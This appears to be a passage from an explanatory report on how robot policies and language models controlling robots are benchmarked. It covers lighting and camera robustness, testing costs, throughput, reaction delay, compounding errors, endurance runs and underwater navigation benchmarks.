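| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

The lighting changes included a 500-fold range of intensity, and π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials throughout. The older π0, another of the three policies, failed every trial with strong shadows or overexposure. The table doesn't give its success rate on the same two tasks under nominal conditions, so it is hard to tell how many of these failures were due to the light.

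The wrist camera was the weak point for all three. Yang and colleagues shifted the cameras by random amounts and estimated which displacements were common among successful trials. If $d$ is the displacement and every displacement is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(d \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid d) .$$

A flat curve would mean that moving the camera made no difference. The wrist camera's curve peaked sharply near zero, so the policies succeeded mostly when that camera was close to its usual position. The external camera's curve was broader.

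This fits the LIBERO-Plus findings. A policy that relies on its wrist camera can tolerate poor room lighting and a moved external camera, but may fail if the wrist camera is knocked. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a policy can score well by relying on its wrist camera without being tested on the main risk of doing so.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) tests π0.5 on a real two-armed robot. In one task, the robot must pass a flower from one arm to the other in mid-air and then put it in a vase. π0.5 succeeded nine times in ten in normal light, but only five times in ten when the researchers dimmed the white light and switched on a coloured one that cycled 1.5 times a second. On an easier task, moving a cucumber between plates, its success rate fell from nine in ten to seven in ten.

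Both results can be true, because the tests differed in almost everything except the model's name. The RoboLab version of π0.5 had trained on a large collection of single-arm recordings, while the flower version had further training on 160 demonstrations of that task. Dropping a banana into a bowl also allows more error than a mid-air handover. The RoboLab tests of colour and brightness compared one setting with another, while the coloured light on the real robot kept changing as it moved. Each plan covered about one second of movement, during which the light went through one and a half cycles, so successive plans could start from pictures in quite different colours.

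Chance may also explain some of the difference. If the light had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine successes against five would still occur about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The evidence for other weaknesses is stronger. With a chequered cloth on the table, π0.5 completed the flower task only twice in ten trials, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 comparisons. With extra flowers beside the target, it succeeded three times.

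For the researchers' own model, the effect of the coloured light depended heavily on the task. The model still moved the cucumber nine times in ten, but its successes with the flower fell from eight to two. The evidence supports the claim that π0.5 can do simple pick-and-place tasks under a wide range of steady lighting, but not the broader claim that either model is "robust to lighting".

### The cost of testing combinations

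Real kitchens usually differ from a laboratory in more than one respect. Suppose a tester wants to cover six factors at five settings each, counting the nominal one, with ten trials per condition. Each trial takes two minutes, including resetting the scene.

| Design | Conditions | Trials | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 | 250 | About 8 hours |
| One or two factors at a time | 25 + 15 × 4 × 4 = 265 | 2,650 | About 88 hours |
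| Every combination | 5⁶ = 15,625 | 156,250 | About 5,200 hours |

Testing every combination for one task and one policy would take two and a half years of 40-hour weeks, even with only ten trials per condition. According to Yang and colleagues, the 95% margin of error for ten trials is about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and reducing it to ±10 points takes about 100 trials. Running 100 trials per condition would raise the shortest design to 83 hours.

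Changing one condition at a time takes fewer trials than testing combinations, but it misses interactions between conditions. A robot might cope with dim light by relying on its wrist camera, and with a displaced wrist camera by relying on its external one. If both changes occurred together, it could be left without a usable view.

Fei and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of factors for OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, with 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. Let $s_{00}$ be the nominal success rate, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure, a covariance, simplifies to

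$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2} .$$

$\Delta$ is zero when the losses multiply. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally, 72% in dim light and 54% with the camera moved. It keeps 80% of its successes in dim light and 60% with the camera moved, so multiplying gives a success rate of 90% × 0.8 × 0.6 = 43.2% for both changes together. If the measured rate is lower than this, $\Delta$ is negative. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so multiplying the results of single-factor tests would have overestimated the model's robustness.

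### Choosing the most informative conditions

If a tester can run only 100 real trials, it helps to choose them well. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to choose each condition based on the results so far. They trained π0 further on three tasks with a real arm: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table (three settings) and the position of the external camera (three settings).

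The method starts with 30 conditions chosen at random. An operator runs a trial in each and scores it with partial credit, for example from 0 for no progress to 6 for a block in the pot. The researchers then fit a second model, called a surrogate, which predicts the score for every untested condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A selection rule picks the next condition, the robot attempts it, and the researchers update the surrogate with the result. They repeat these steps until the budget runs out.

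The combination that worked best overall used a group of neural networks as the surrogate, each trained separately on the same results. It chose conditions by the rule

$$\text{value of testing } x = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H[y \mid x, \omega]\big] ,$$

where $y$ is the score, $\omega$ stands for one of the networks and $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty of the group as a whole, and the second is the average uncertainty of its members. Suppose half the networks confidently predict success with the block in the far corner, and half confidently predict failure. The first term is high and the second is low, so a trial there would be informative. If every network predicts that the result could go either way, both terms are high and another trial would teach them less.

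To check the method, Liao and colleagues ran the robot in every condition it could reach, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. They then replayed the selection process on the stored results. With a limit of 100 trials, active selection usually needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random selection to reach random selection's best accuracy.

The gain is useful but modest, at 20 to 40 minutes saved per task in this experiment, and random selection was already a strong baseline. The saving might grow with more factors or slower trials, but Liao and colleagues haven't yet tested this. The replay also relied on one stored result per condition. They considered this reasonable because the robot behaved consistently in repeated trials, but it might not be reasonable for a less predictable policy.

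Object position affected the scores most, followed by camera position and then table height. The effects roughly added up, so changing camera position and table height together lowered the scores by about the sum of the two separate losses.

This finding is compatible with the negative interactions in LIBERO-Plus. In the earlier example, dim light lowers the success rate by 18 points and the camera move lowers it by 36. Adding the losses predicts 90% − 18 − 36 = 36% for both changes together, which is below the 43.2% from multiplying. Whenever two changes each do harm, losses that add up give a negative $\Delta$. If only single-factor results are available, adding the losses therefore gives a better cautious first estimate than multiplying the fractions of the success rate that remain after each change.

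### Who chooses the factors and their ranges

Liao and colleagues point out that the ranking of factors in their active-testing experiment depends on how much they changed each one. The new object positions were about 6 inches from those in the training demonstrations, the new camera position was about 2.5 feet from the old ones, and the new table height differed by one inch. A table four inches higher might have made height the top-ranked factor. Lighting was not ranked because they held it constant.

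*RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the range over which a factor varies can matter more than the number of factors. On one of the real robots tested, the policy succeeded in 46% of trials when the background and the number of distracting objects were changed, and in 60% when the lighting was changed as well. The two-factor test put ten distracting objects on the table and the three-factor test only three, so the added lighting change almost certainly isn't why the policy did better.

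The people who build a benchmark usually choose how much each condition varies, and often they are also developing a policy to test on it. Even in good faith, a team will naturally think of the changes that its own method addresses. Readers also can't tell from the word "lighting" whether the team dimmed a lamp or made it flash. LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty based on how well four existing models performed. These levels are useful for comparing models, but "level 5" doesn't correspond to any particular kind of home.

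Testers can reduce the problem by reporting results in physical units and at several strengths. Wang and colleagues did this for clutter in a bowl-stacking task, adding from zero to ten distracting objects. The success rate of the strongest rival method fell from 80% to 55%, while their own policy reached 90% with ten objects. A buyer can use such results to look up the success rate for the amount of clutter in their own kitchen. Better still, a tester could measure the lighting, table heights and clutter in a sample of real homes and set the ranges from those.

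### Training on the changes in the test

A developer who knows which factors a test varies can also vary them in the training data. Fei and colleagues did this, using the software that generates LIBERO-Plus to make more than 20,000 training examples. Their model's overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

Whether this defeats the test depends on what the score is for. Someone buying a robot for a dim kitchen wants it to work in dim light, and has no reason to object if it practised in those conditions. Domain randomisation, a standard training method that varies a simulator's settings, relies on this kind of practice. But a researcher who wants to know how a policy will handle changes that nobody anticipated learns much less from the 92.8%. The Colosseum avoids the problem by forbidding altered scenes in training. That rule is hard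 to apply to models such as π0.5, whose large training sets already contain many rooms and lighting conditions.

Training on the changes can also help separate unfamiliar conditions from difficult ones. Pumacay and colleagues found that the success rate of one policy, PerAct, fell from about 34.5% in trials without changes to 6.4% with all the changes at once. When they trained it on scenes with all the changes, it reached about 27.5%, so unfamiliarity explains perhaps three-quarters of the gap. The rest may be because the altered scenes are harder, or because 100 demonstrations per task were too few to cover so much variety. More varied examples don't solve every problem. In LIBERO-Plus, similar training raised the score for unfamiliar starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

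The best evidence of broader robustness comes from testing policies on factors that were not varied in training. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained policies on images with varied cameras, lighting and clutter, and raised real-robot success by about 40% on average over ordinary imitation. They tested the same three factors, so the result shows that the training worked for those factors but not whether it helps with others. Wang and colleagues varied only the backgrounds in their training images, then tested their policy under 20 new lighting conditions, four of which changed during the trial. In a task that involved opening a pot and putting corn inside, the policy succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 30% for the best competing method. Their method also trained the policy to focus on the objects it was handling, which may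 be why varying the backgrounds also helped with new lighting.

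## Distance, time limits and endurance

The lighting and camera tests mostly kept objects within the robot's reach and counted slow and fast successes the same. A robot that fetches a mug from another room also has to recognise it from farther away, get there and back, finish soon enough to be useful, and keep working all day. A robot can meet one of these demands and fail another, so each needs its own measurement.

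### Viewing distance

An object's image shrinks in proportion to its distance from the camera. In the simplest camera model,

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z},$$

where $W$ is the object's real width, $Z$ its distance, $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels and $w$ the width of the image in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, an object 5 cm wide spans 60 pixels at 0.5 m and 10 pixels at 3 m. If the object is square, it covers 3,600 pixels at the shorter distance and 100 at the longer one.

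Small errors in the image also matter more at long range. Suppose a policy estimates distance using the object's real size. Measuring the object as 59 pixels instead of 60 at half a metre puts the estimate off by less than a centimetre, while measuring it as 9 pixels instead of 10 at 3 m puts it off by about 33 cm.

Many simulated tests use coarser images. The cameras in RoboCasa365 and the LIBERO-10 test produce images 256 pixels wide. With a 60-degree field of view, such a camera has a focal length of about 222 pixels, so the same object would be less than 4 pixels wide at 3 m.

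Moving a camera back changes both the view and the amount of detail, and either could lower the score. A tester can check which is responsible by leaving the camera in place and reducing the resolution until the object spans as many pixels as it would from farther away. If the success rate falls just as much, lost detail is probably the cause, and a sharper camera or a zoom lens may help. If it barely falls, the unfamiliar view is probably the cause.

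A mobile robot fetching a mug only needs to identify it from across the room well enough to set off towards it. It can judge the position of the handle when it arrives. Testers should therefore score its recognition at several distances, separately from its grasping.

### Distance travelled

The farther a robot travels, the more likely it is to fall, get lost or overheat. The best-known early tests of distance were the Grand Challenges of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 2004, driverless vehicles had to cross about 142 miles (229 km) of the Mojave Desert. None finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, a little over 7 miles. In 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile (212 km) desert course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

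No vehicle finished the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, so all of them scored zero by that standard. Distance covered was a more informative measure, both for ranking the vehicles and for tracking progress. In the 2005 race, all but one went farther than Sandstorm, which had gone the farthest in 2004. Nobody could steer the vehicles during either race. Teams received the route, as a list of coordinates, only about two hours before the start, so they could practise driving in deserts but couldn't rehearse the course.

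The humanoid half-marathons in Beijing were shorter, at 21.1 km, and allowed much more help. In 2025, only 6 of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, followed a human runner who wore a signalling device, and its crew changed its batteries three times.

More than 100 teams entered in April 2026, and the organisers allowed both autonomous and remotely controlled robots. Officials multiplied the times of the remotely controlled robots by 1.2, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The finishing times in the table come from CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

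| Robot | Time on the course | Ranked time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 winner | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 2.2 m/s |
| Honor's remotely controlled Lightning, 2026 | 48 min 19 s | 57 min 59 s | 7.3 m/s |
| Honor's autonomous Lightning, 2026 winner | 50 min 26 s | 50 min 26 s | 7.0 m/s |

Without the multiplier, the remotely controlled robot would have won by about two minutes. Any multiplier above roughly 1.04 would have reversed the order, so the result didn't depend on the exact choice of 1.2.

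"Autonomous" meant that nobody steered the robot, but people could still help it. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded battery swaps, rule violations and penalties. China Daily (2026) reported that robots and human runners used separate lanes and that the robots had up to 3 hours and 40 minutes to finish. According to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, and all the robots had rehearsed the course and ran with support crews behind them. Lightning beat the human world record, but it also hit a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it up.

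The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the magazine that the race was a "publicity stunt" because the robots didn't have to interact with people or find their way through an unmapped place. That is a fair objection to treating the result as evidence of general ability, but the threefold increase in the winning speed does show progress in hardware. Yanran Ding, a robotics researcher at the University of Michigan, pointed to cooling, which limits how long motors can run hard. Honor addressed this with a liquid-cooling system adapted from its smartphones.

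A race could measure independence better by publishing the distance each robot covered between interventions. A robot that finished with two battery swaps and one fall that required help would average about 7 km per intervention. Reporting the swaps and falls separately would show whether it needed a larger battery or better balance.

### Time to completion and time limits

A policy's success rate depends on the time limit. Suppose policy A always takes 60 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while policy B always takes 30 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time. With a 45-second limit, A scores zero and B scores 80%, but raising the limit to 90 seconds lifts A's score to 95% and leaves B's unchanged.

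A tester can avoid relying on one limit by recording the time of every success and plotting

$$F(t) = \frac{\text{trials that succeed within time } t}{\text{all trials}}.$$

The curve of success rate against time limit rises as more trials succeed and levels off at the success rate without a deadline. If two policies' curves cross, which policy is better depends on how long the user can wait. The average time of successful trials can't replace the curve, because a policy that solves only the easy cases may look fast.

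Some tests base the time limit on a person's speed. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of household challenges that includes using a key and spreading peanut butter, allows a robot ten times as long as Benjie took. It also requires an uncut, normal-speed video of the robot working autonomously.

Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had a 52% success rate on these tasks and made 72% of the possible progress on average. The company had not done everything it could to raise the success rate. According to Understanding AI, the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the robots spent roughly 8 to 19 times as long per success as a person would need.

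### Throughput and the cost of failure

Throughput is the number of successes in a given period. It combines speed and reliability, but the result depends on what happens after a failure. If each attempt takes $t$ seconds, a fraction $p$ succeed, and each failure costs another $R$ seconds to reset the scene, then

$$\text{successes per hour} = \frac{3600\,p}{t + (1-p)R}.$$

The formula assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that a success needs no reset. The table applies it to policies A and B.

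| Reset after each failure | Policy A: 95% in 60 s | Policy B: 80% in 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 successes an hour | 96 |
| 130 seconds | About 51 | About 51 |
| 5 minutes | About 46 | 32 |

B is better where a failure just leaves the item in its bin for another try, while A is better where a failure means sweeping up broken glass. If each reset takes five minutes, B averages 75 seconds of reset time per success, compared with about 16 for A. If a person does the resetting and could do the original task in less than 75 seconds, B creates more human work than it saves.

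Throughput can also fall sharply when the success rate falls only slightly. In RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, a language model's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% when researchers stopped telling it how far the robot's movements had missed their targets. But the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. If those averages include failed trials, successes per hour fell by half, from about 1.7 to 0.8.

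PhAIL, a benchmark on real hardware in which a robot arm moves items from one container to another, reports throughput as a main result. *Introducing PhAIL* describes tests of four vision-language-action models with the same arm and objects, which measured items moved per hour and the average time between failures or requests for help. According to Smith's *PhAIL*, the best model at launch reached 5% of human throughput and needed help every four minutes. These two figures need better confirmation because the source is an AI-generated news item based on a single Reddit post.

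Long working hours can partly compensate for slowness. Epoch AI says robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but notes that a robot might work 20 hours a day, which would match two to seven hours of human work. At 5% of human throughput, the robot would do only one hour of human work a day. If it also needed help every four minutes, someone would have to step in 300 times a day, so the extra hours would save little labour.

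### Reaction delay and simulators that pause

Reaction delay is the time between a change in the scene and the robot's response to it. It includes the time needed to take the picture, run the model, send the command and start the motors. If an object moves at speed $v$ and the delay is $\tau$, it travels $v\tau$ before the robot responds. A part on a conveyor moving at 0.2 m/s travels 2 cm during a 0.1 s delay and 2 m during a 10 s delay.

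A policy can be fast on average and still react slowly. Many policies plan a short burst of movements and carry it out before processing new sensor data. This keeps the arm moving smoothly, but if someone moves a mug the robot is reaching for just after a one-second burst begins, the robot may keep reaching for the old position until the burst ends.

Delay is a particular problem for general-purpose language models. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each command. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model couldn't produce commands fast enough.

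This weakness would not show up in many simulators, because they advance only when they receive a command. A falling cup stays in mid-air and a conveyor stands still until the model responds. The LIBERO-10 test limits the number of model calls and control steps, but not how long each call takes. If each of the 80 permitted calls took 15 seconds, the calls would take 20 minutes in a trial with at most 45 seconds of arm movement.

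A tester can correct for this by letting simulated time run during each call. In a simulator with 20 steps a second, a two-second reply would take 40 steps, during which the robot would hold still or continue its last command. The tester can then measure the effect of delay by comparing scores on the same trials with the simulator paused during calls and with it running. The effect may be small for a mug on a table unless there is a deadline, but for a part on a moving conveyor, delay could reduce the score to zero.

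Developers can also give the slow and fast parts of a task to different models. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has gone out of sight. GPT-6 Astra chooses the next subgoal, π0.5 carries it out, and a smaller model checks whether it is complete. In the meantime, π0.5 keeps responding to new images. The system succeeded in 79% of trials, averaging 3.6 calls to GPT-6 Astra and 81 seconds per trial. This arrangement reduces the delay in controlling the arm, but the system still has to wait for the slower model when a change requires a new plan.

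### Language models on real arms

When a model controls a physical robot, time keeps passing while the model computes its next action. In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models controlled physical arms in its lab. The models attempted eight tasks, each taking about half an hour. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) calls the test a first step and follows it with a simulated humanoid benchmark.

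A human baseline can help explain such times, but what it shows depends on how the person does the task. Timing someone who works by hand shows how far the whole system is from replacing a worker. Timing someone who steers the same arm remotely isolates the model's contribution, because the gripper and motors are the same. If the remote operator needed two minutes for a task that took the model half an hour, faster motors would barely help.

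Failures add to the time and cost of each completed task. If every attempt costs $C$ and a fraction $p$ succeed, the average cost per success is $C/p$. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, and that each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model use. If those figures include the failed attempts, each attempt averaged about three minutes and $11.50.

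*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a much lower cost on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. Each trial cost about $5, or roughly $5.60 per success. The setup needed adjustments to handle the model's delay. Because the tasks differ from those in RoboDojo-RC, the difference in cost doesn't show that one setup is more efficient.

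### How errors compound

Long tasks require many things to go right. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and failures are independent, the chance of completing the task is $p^n$. For twenty steps at 95% each, this is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

To complete a twenty-step task 90% of the time, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. An improvement from 95% to 99.5% may look small in a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate of the whole task from 36% to 90%.

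Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all kitchens and succeeds at 90% of steps in the other half. Its average is 95% per step. If failures were independent, it would complete a twenty-step task in about 36% of trials, but it completes about 56% because the failures cluster in the difficult kitchens. Errors can also make later steps harder. A plate that leans across the dishwasher rack may block the next three, which could push the completion rate below 36%.

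Recovery has the opposite effect. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 95% of the time, more than twice as often as without retries. Multiplying single-step scores is therefore a poor substitute for running the whole task, especially if the single-step test ends at the first mistake.

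### Time between interventions and uncut runs

In continuous work, a person often rescues the robot after a failure so it can continue, and testers report the average working time between interventions. This determines roughly how many robots one person can look after. If each robot works for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after at most five, and only if they never need help at the same time. If each works for an hour between one-minute interventions, the limit is 61.

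The share of time a robot runs without help is less informative. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a robot at a laundry that ran autonomously 92% of the time. The remaining 8%, nearly five minutes in every hour, could be one long repair or about 29 ten-second interventions. The frequent interventions would make it much harder for the helper to do anything else. The same article reports that another robot packaged 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds, in a warehouse with minimal human help.

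An uncut video at normal speed can provide evidence of endurance if it shows the robot's whole surroundings and its makers disclose any remote control. But even an hour without help supports only a modest claim. If interventions occur at a constant average rate, with mean time $M$ between them, the chance of seeing none during a run of length $T$ is

$$P(\text{no interventions}) = e^{-T/M}.$$

A robot that needs help every 20 minutes on average has about a 5% chance of getting through an hour without any. One hour without help therefore suggests, with 95% confidence, that the robot needs help no more than once every 20 minutes on average.

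Figure's livestream in May 2026 was much longer. According to Live in the Future, the company planned to have three humanoids sort packages for eight hours but let them continue for about 200. The robots handled nearly 250,000 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds for the group, with no hardware failures. By the same calculation, this suggests the group would average at least 67 hours between hardware failures.

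The livestreamed run is strong evidence of mechanical endurance if the account is accurate, and a public livestream is harder to cherry-pick than a short clip. The run doesn't establish the error rate, because a robot can put a package on the belt with its barcode facing the wrong way without breaking down. Measuring the error rate would require counting the misplaced packages and every time a person stepped in.

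## Working in air, in water and on difficult ground

Moving a robot from air into water, or from a floor onto sand, changes the forces on it and may also disable some sensors and cut the link to the operator. Testers therefore can't treat the medium as just another factor to vary, like lighting or a deadline, which don't affect those forces.

### The physics of air and water

The drag on a body moving through a fluid is

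$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,C_d\,A\,v^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $C_d$ a number that depends on the body's shape, $A$ its frontal area and $v$ its speed relative to the fluid. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Wukong-Omni*, put water at 772 times the density of air. For a body with a frontal area of 0.1 m² and a drag coefficient of 1, moving at 1 m/s, the drag is about 50 N in water and 0.06 N in air. Currents matter for the same reason. A wind of 10 m/s pushes on this body with about 6 N, and a current of only 0.35 m/s pushes just as hard.

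Water also supports weight, so an underwater vehicle can stay at a constant depth using little energy, while a drone has to generate lift to stay in the air. Wukong-Omni, a robot that Liu, Yu and colleagues built for air, land and water, can fly for 5 minutes but hover under water for one to two hours.

Light fades exponentially with distance in water. If $c$ is the rate of loss per metre, the share that remains after $z$ metres is $e^{-cz}$. At $c = 0.2$ per metre, 14% remains after 10 m. If a vehicle uses its own lamp to see an object 10 m away, the light has to travel 20 m to the object and back, which leaves about 2%.

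The water between the camera and the object also scatters light into the lens. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AQUAACT*, model the resulting image as

$$I = J e^{-\beta^D d} + B^{\infty}\left(1 - e^{-\beta^B d}\right),$$

where $J$ is the image without water, $B^{\infty}$ the colour of the haze, $d$ the distance, and the two $\beta$ values the rates at which the object fades and the haze builds up. If both rates are 0.2 per metre, an object 10 m away keeps 14% of its own brightness, and the haze reaches 86% of its full strength. A brighter lamp on the vehicle brightens the haze too, so the robot usually has to move closer.

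Satellite positioning and most radio fail under water. Sound works, but takes about a second to travel 1.5 km. An operator at that distance would see a problem one second late, and the reply would take another second to arrive. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s would travel 2 m in that time. A radio signal in air makes the same round trip in about 10 microseconds.

### How the difficulties combine

An underwater vehicle may drift while its policy processes a dim image, unlike an arm bolted to a table. Perez-Haiek, Macesanu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied at Sea*, point out that waves and currents keep moving the vehicle and its camera, so a stationary object appears to move. In their pool tests, policies took about 0.11 seconds on average to plan each burst of 20 movements. A vehicle swaying at 0.3 m/s would move about 3 cm in that time, which could be enough to make it miss a thin rod.

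Poor visibility makes this worse because it forces the vehicle to work close to things it might hit. Its position may also be uncertain. Many underwater vehicles estimate their position with a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed. A steady speed error of 1 cm/s puts the estimated position off by 36 m after an hour. *AquaWAM* (2026) describes tests on USIM, a simulated underwater benchmark with 20 tasks and 700 trials per model. In one version, the velocity log fails partway through every trial and never recovers.

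*One Ocean, Many Tasks* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that combines a map of the seabed with currents from an ocean forecasting service. It has ten tasks at three tiers, and each higher tier combines stronger currents, tighter tolerances, longer routes and harder sensing. Between the second and third tiers, the average success rate of a hand-written controller fell from 84.6% to 29.0%. A policy trained to imitate that controller fell from 58.6% to 6.0%.

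One of the tasks is to stay in place, which takes no skill for a fixed arm. The controller succeeded in all 50 trials at the second tier but in only 14% at the third, and the learned policy failed every trial at both.

The tiers represent the sea more realistically than changing a single factor would, but they can't show which difficulty caused the extra failures. A tester could find out by starting at the hardest tier and easing one condition at a time. If a weaker current alone restored most of the lost successes, the current would be the main limit.

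### OceanGym

*OceanGym* (Xue, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests general-purpose models that accept images in a simulated sea of about 800 m by 800 m. In five of its eight task domains, an underwater vehicle must find an object (a small robot, oil drums, an electrical box, a sunken ship or a crashed aircraft). Two others involve inspecting an oil pipe and a wind turbine, and the last is docking. The water is well lit at a depth of 50 m, but at 500 m the vehicle depends on artificial light and can see at most about 10 m.

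The vehicle has cameras and sonar (imaging by sound) facing in six directions. For up to half an hour, the model chooses one of eight movements and the size of that movement every 30 seconds. Each task has three starting points, with three runs from each.

A vehicle scores 100 if it is within 30 m of the target and 0 if it is more than 100 m away, with the score falling linearly in between. The distance is measured at the vehicle's closest approach if it detects the target, and at its final position otherwise. The models scored poorly even though this rule is generous in deep water, where a vehicle could earn full marks by stopping 25 m from oil drums that never appeared on its cameras.

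Four of the eight tasks appear at both depths. The table gives the average score on those four, calculated from the individual results.

| | Shallow water | Deep water |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.4 | 6.4 |
| People steering by keyboard | 100 | 79.8 |

GPT-4o mini scored highest over all eight shallow tasks, with 18.4. Its lead over GLM-4.5V disappears on the four shared tasks, so the ranking depends on which tasks are counted. Xue and colleagues report a human average of 69.6 for deep water, but their four task scores (40.8, 100, 78.2 and 100) average 79.8. People struggled only with the oil drums and, to a lesser extent, the pipe.

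If we ignore depth, a vehicle that ends at a random point averages about 2 points. The models did better than chance, although starting near a target would also raise a score. When Xue and colleagues extended the missions to as long as three hours, scores rose and then levelled off. The models forgot where they had been and misidentified what they saw.

In separate tests, models had to identify objects in images without having to steer. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model, scoring 59.2% in shallow water and 37.9% in deep water, compared with 100% and 92.4% for people. Adding sonar images helped people consistently but models only sometimes. In one shallow-water test, sonar raised GPT-5.2's score from 36.7% to 73.3% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to 33.3%. A small detector trained on sonar improved the results, so the models probably struggled partly because they had seen few sonar images.

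The steering scores come from models that are now old, and Xue and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro only on the identification tests. Newer models recognise underwater objects much better. On a different set of underwater questions in *NereidVLA* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Sol located the target correctly 91.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 85.1%. When asked which way to move next, they were right only 33.2% and 26.7% of the time.

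Xue and colleagues also did some of the work in a real sea, using physical copies of the simulated objects. Their sonar detector, trained in simulation, helped GPT-4o mini interpret real sonar images, but it did poorly on objects that were not in the simulator.

### Two very different underwater scores

Results from autumn 2026 range from near-total failure to success in most trials. Wu and colleagues trained seven policies on recordings of people piloting a simulated underwater vehicle, then tested each in 50 trials. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 10. Two smaller policies, which lacked π0.5's large-scale training on land robots, succeeded in 9 each. The vehicle collided with something in 72% of all trials.

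Zhao and colleagues reported that NereidVLA, a vision-language-action model trained on about two million marine examples before it was trained to navigate, succeeded in 84.4% of 500 simulated trials. The trials covered 100 navigation problems, each under five combinations of lighting and water conditions. An otherwise matched model trained without the marine examples succeeded in 72.4%.

Both teams included a pipeline task, and the results could hardly differ more.

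| | Zhao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the pipeline task | 86.4% of 125 trials | None of 70 trials, over seven policies |
| What the policy outputs | A path for the next five seconds, which a separate controller follows | Joystick positions, ten times a second |
| Training demonstrations, all tasks | About 4,600, by an automatic expert | 365, by human pilots |
| Success condition | Task done in time without a safety violation | At least 75% of the pipe segment seen and the far end reached within 5 m |

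The 86-point gap doesn't measure the difference between the models alone, because NereidVLA had more than ten times as many demonstrations and its controller handled the moment-to-moment steering. Wu and colleagues also used each model's default training settings, so careful tuning might raise their scores. Most policies began correctly and then drifted away, spun in place or touched the seabed. π0.5 circled a shipwreck in all five trials from right to left but in none from left to right, which suggests that it had learned particular routes more than the general skill of inspecting a wreck.

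These scores don't contradict Epoch AI's finding that underwater navigation is already in commercial use. Wu and colleagues explain that conventional systems work reliably in the conditions they were built for, but engineers have to add and tune components for each new task or site. The benchmarks test whether a learned policy can handle new tasks and sites without that work.

### Real vehicles in pools and at sea

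NereidVLA also steered a real vehicle in a laboratory pool, with no training in that pool. It succeeded in 63 of 80 trials (79%). The success rate was 95% for avoiding obstacles but 60% for getting through a narrow passage. A computer outside the vehicle ran the model, so the trials did not test whether the vehicle could work without outside contact.

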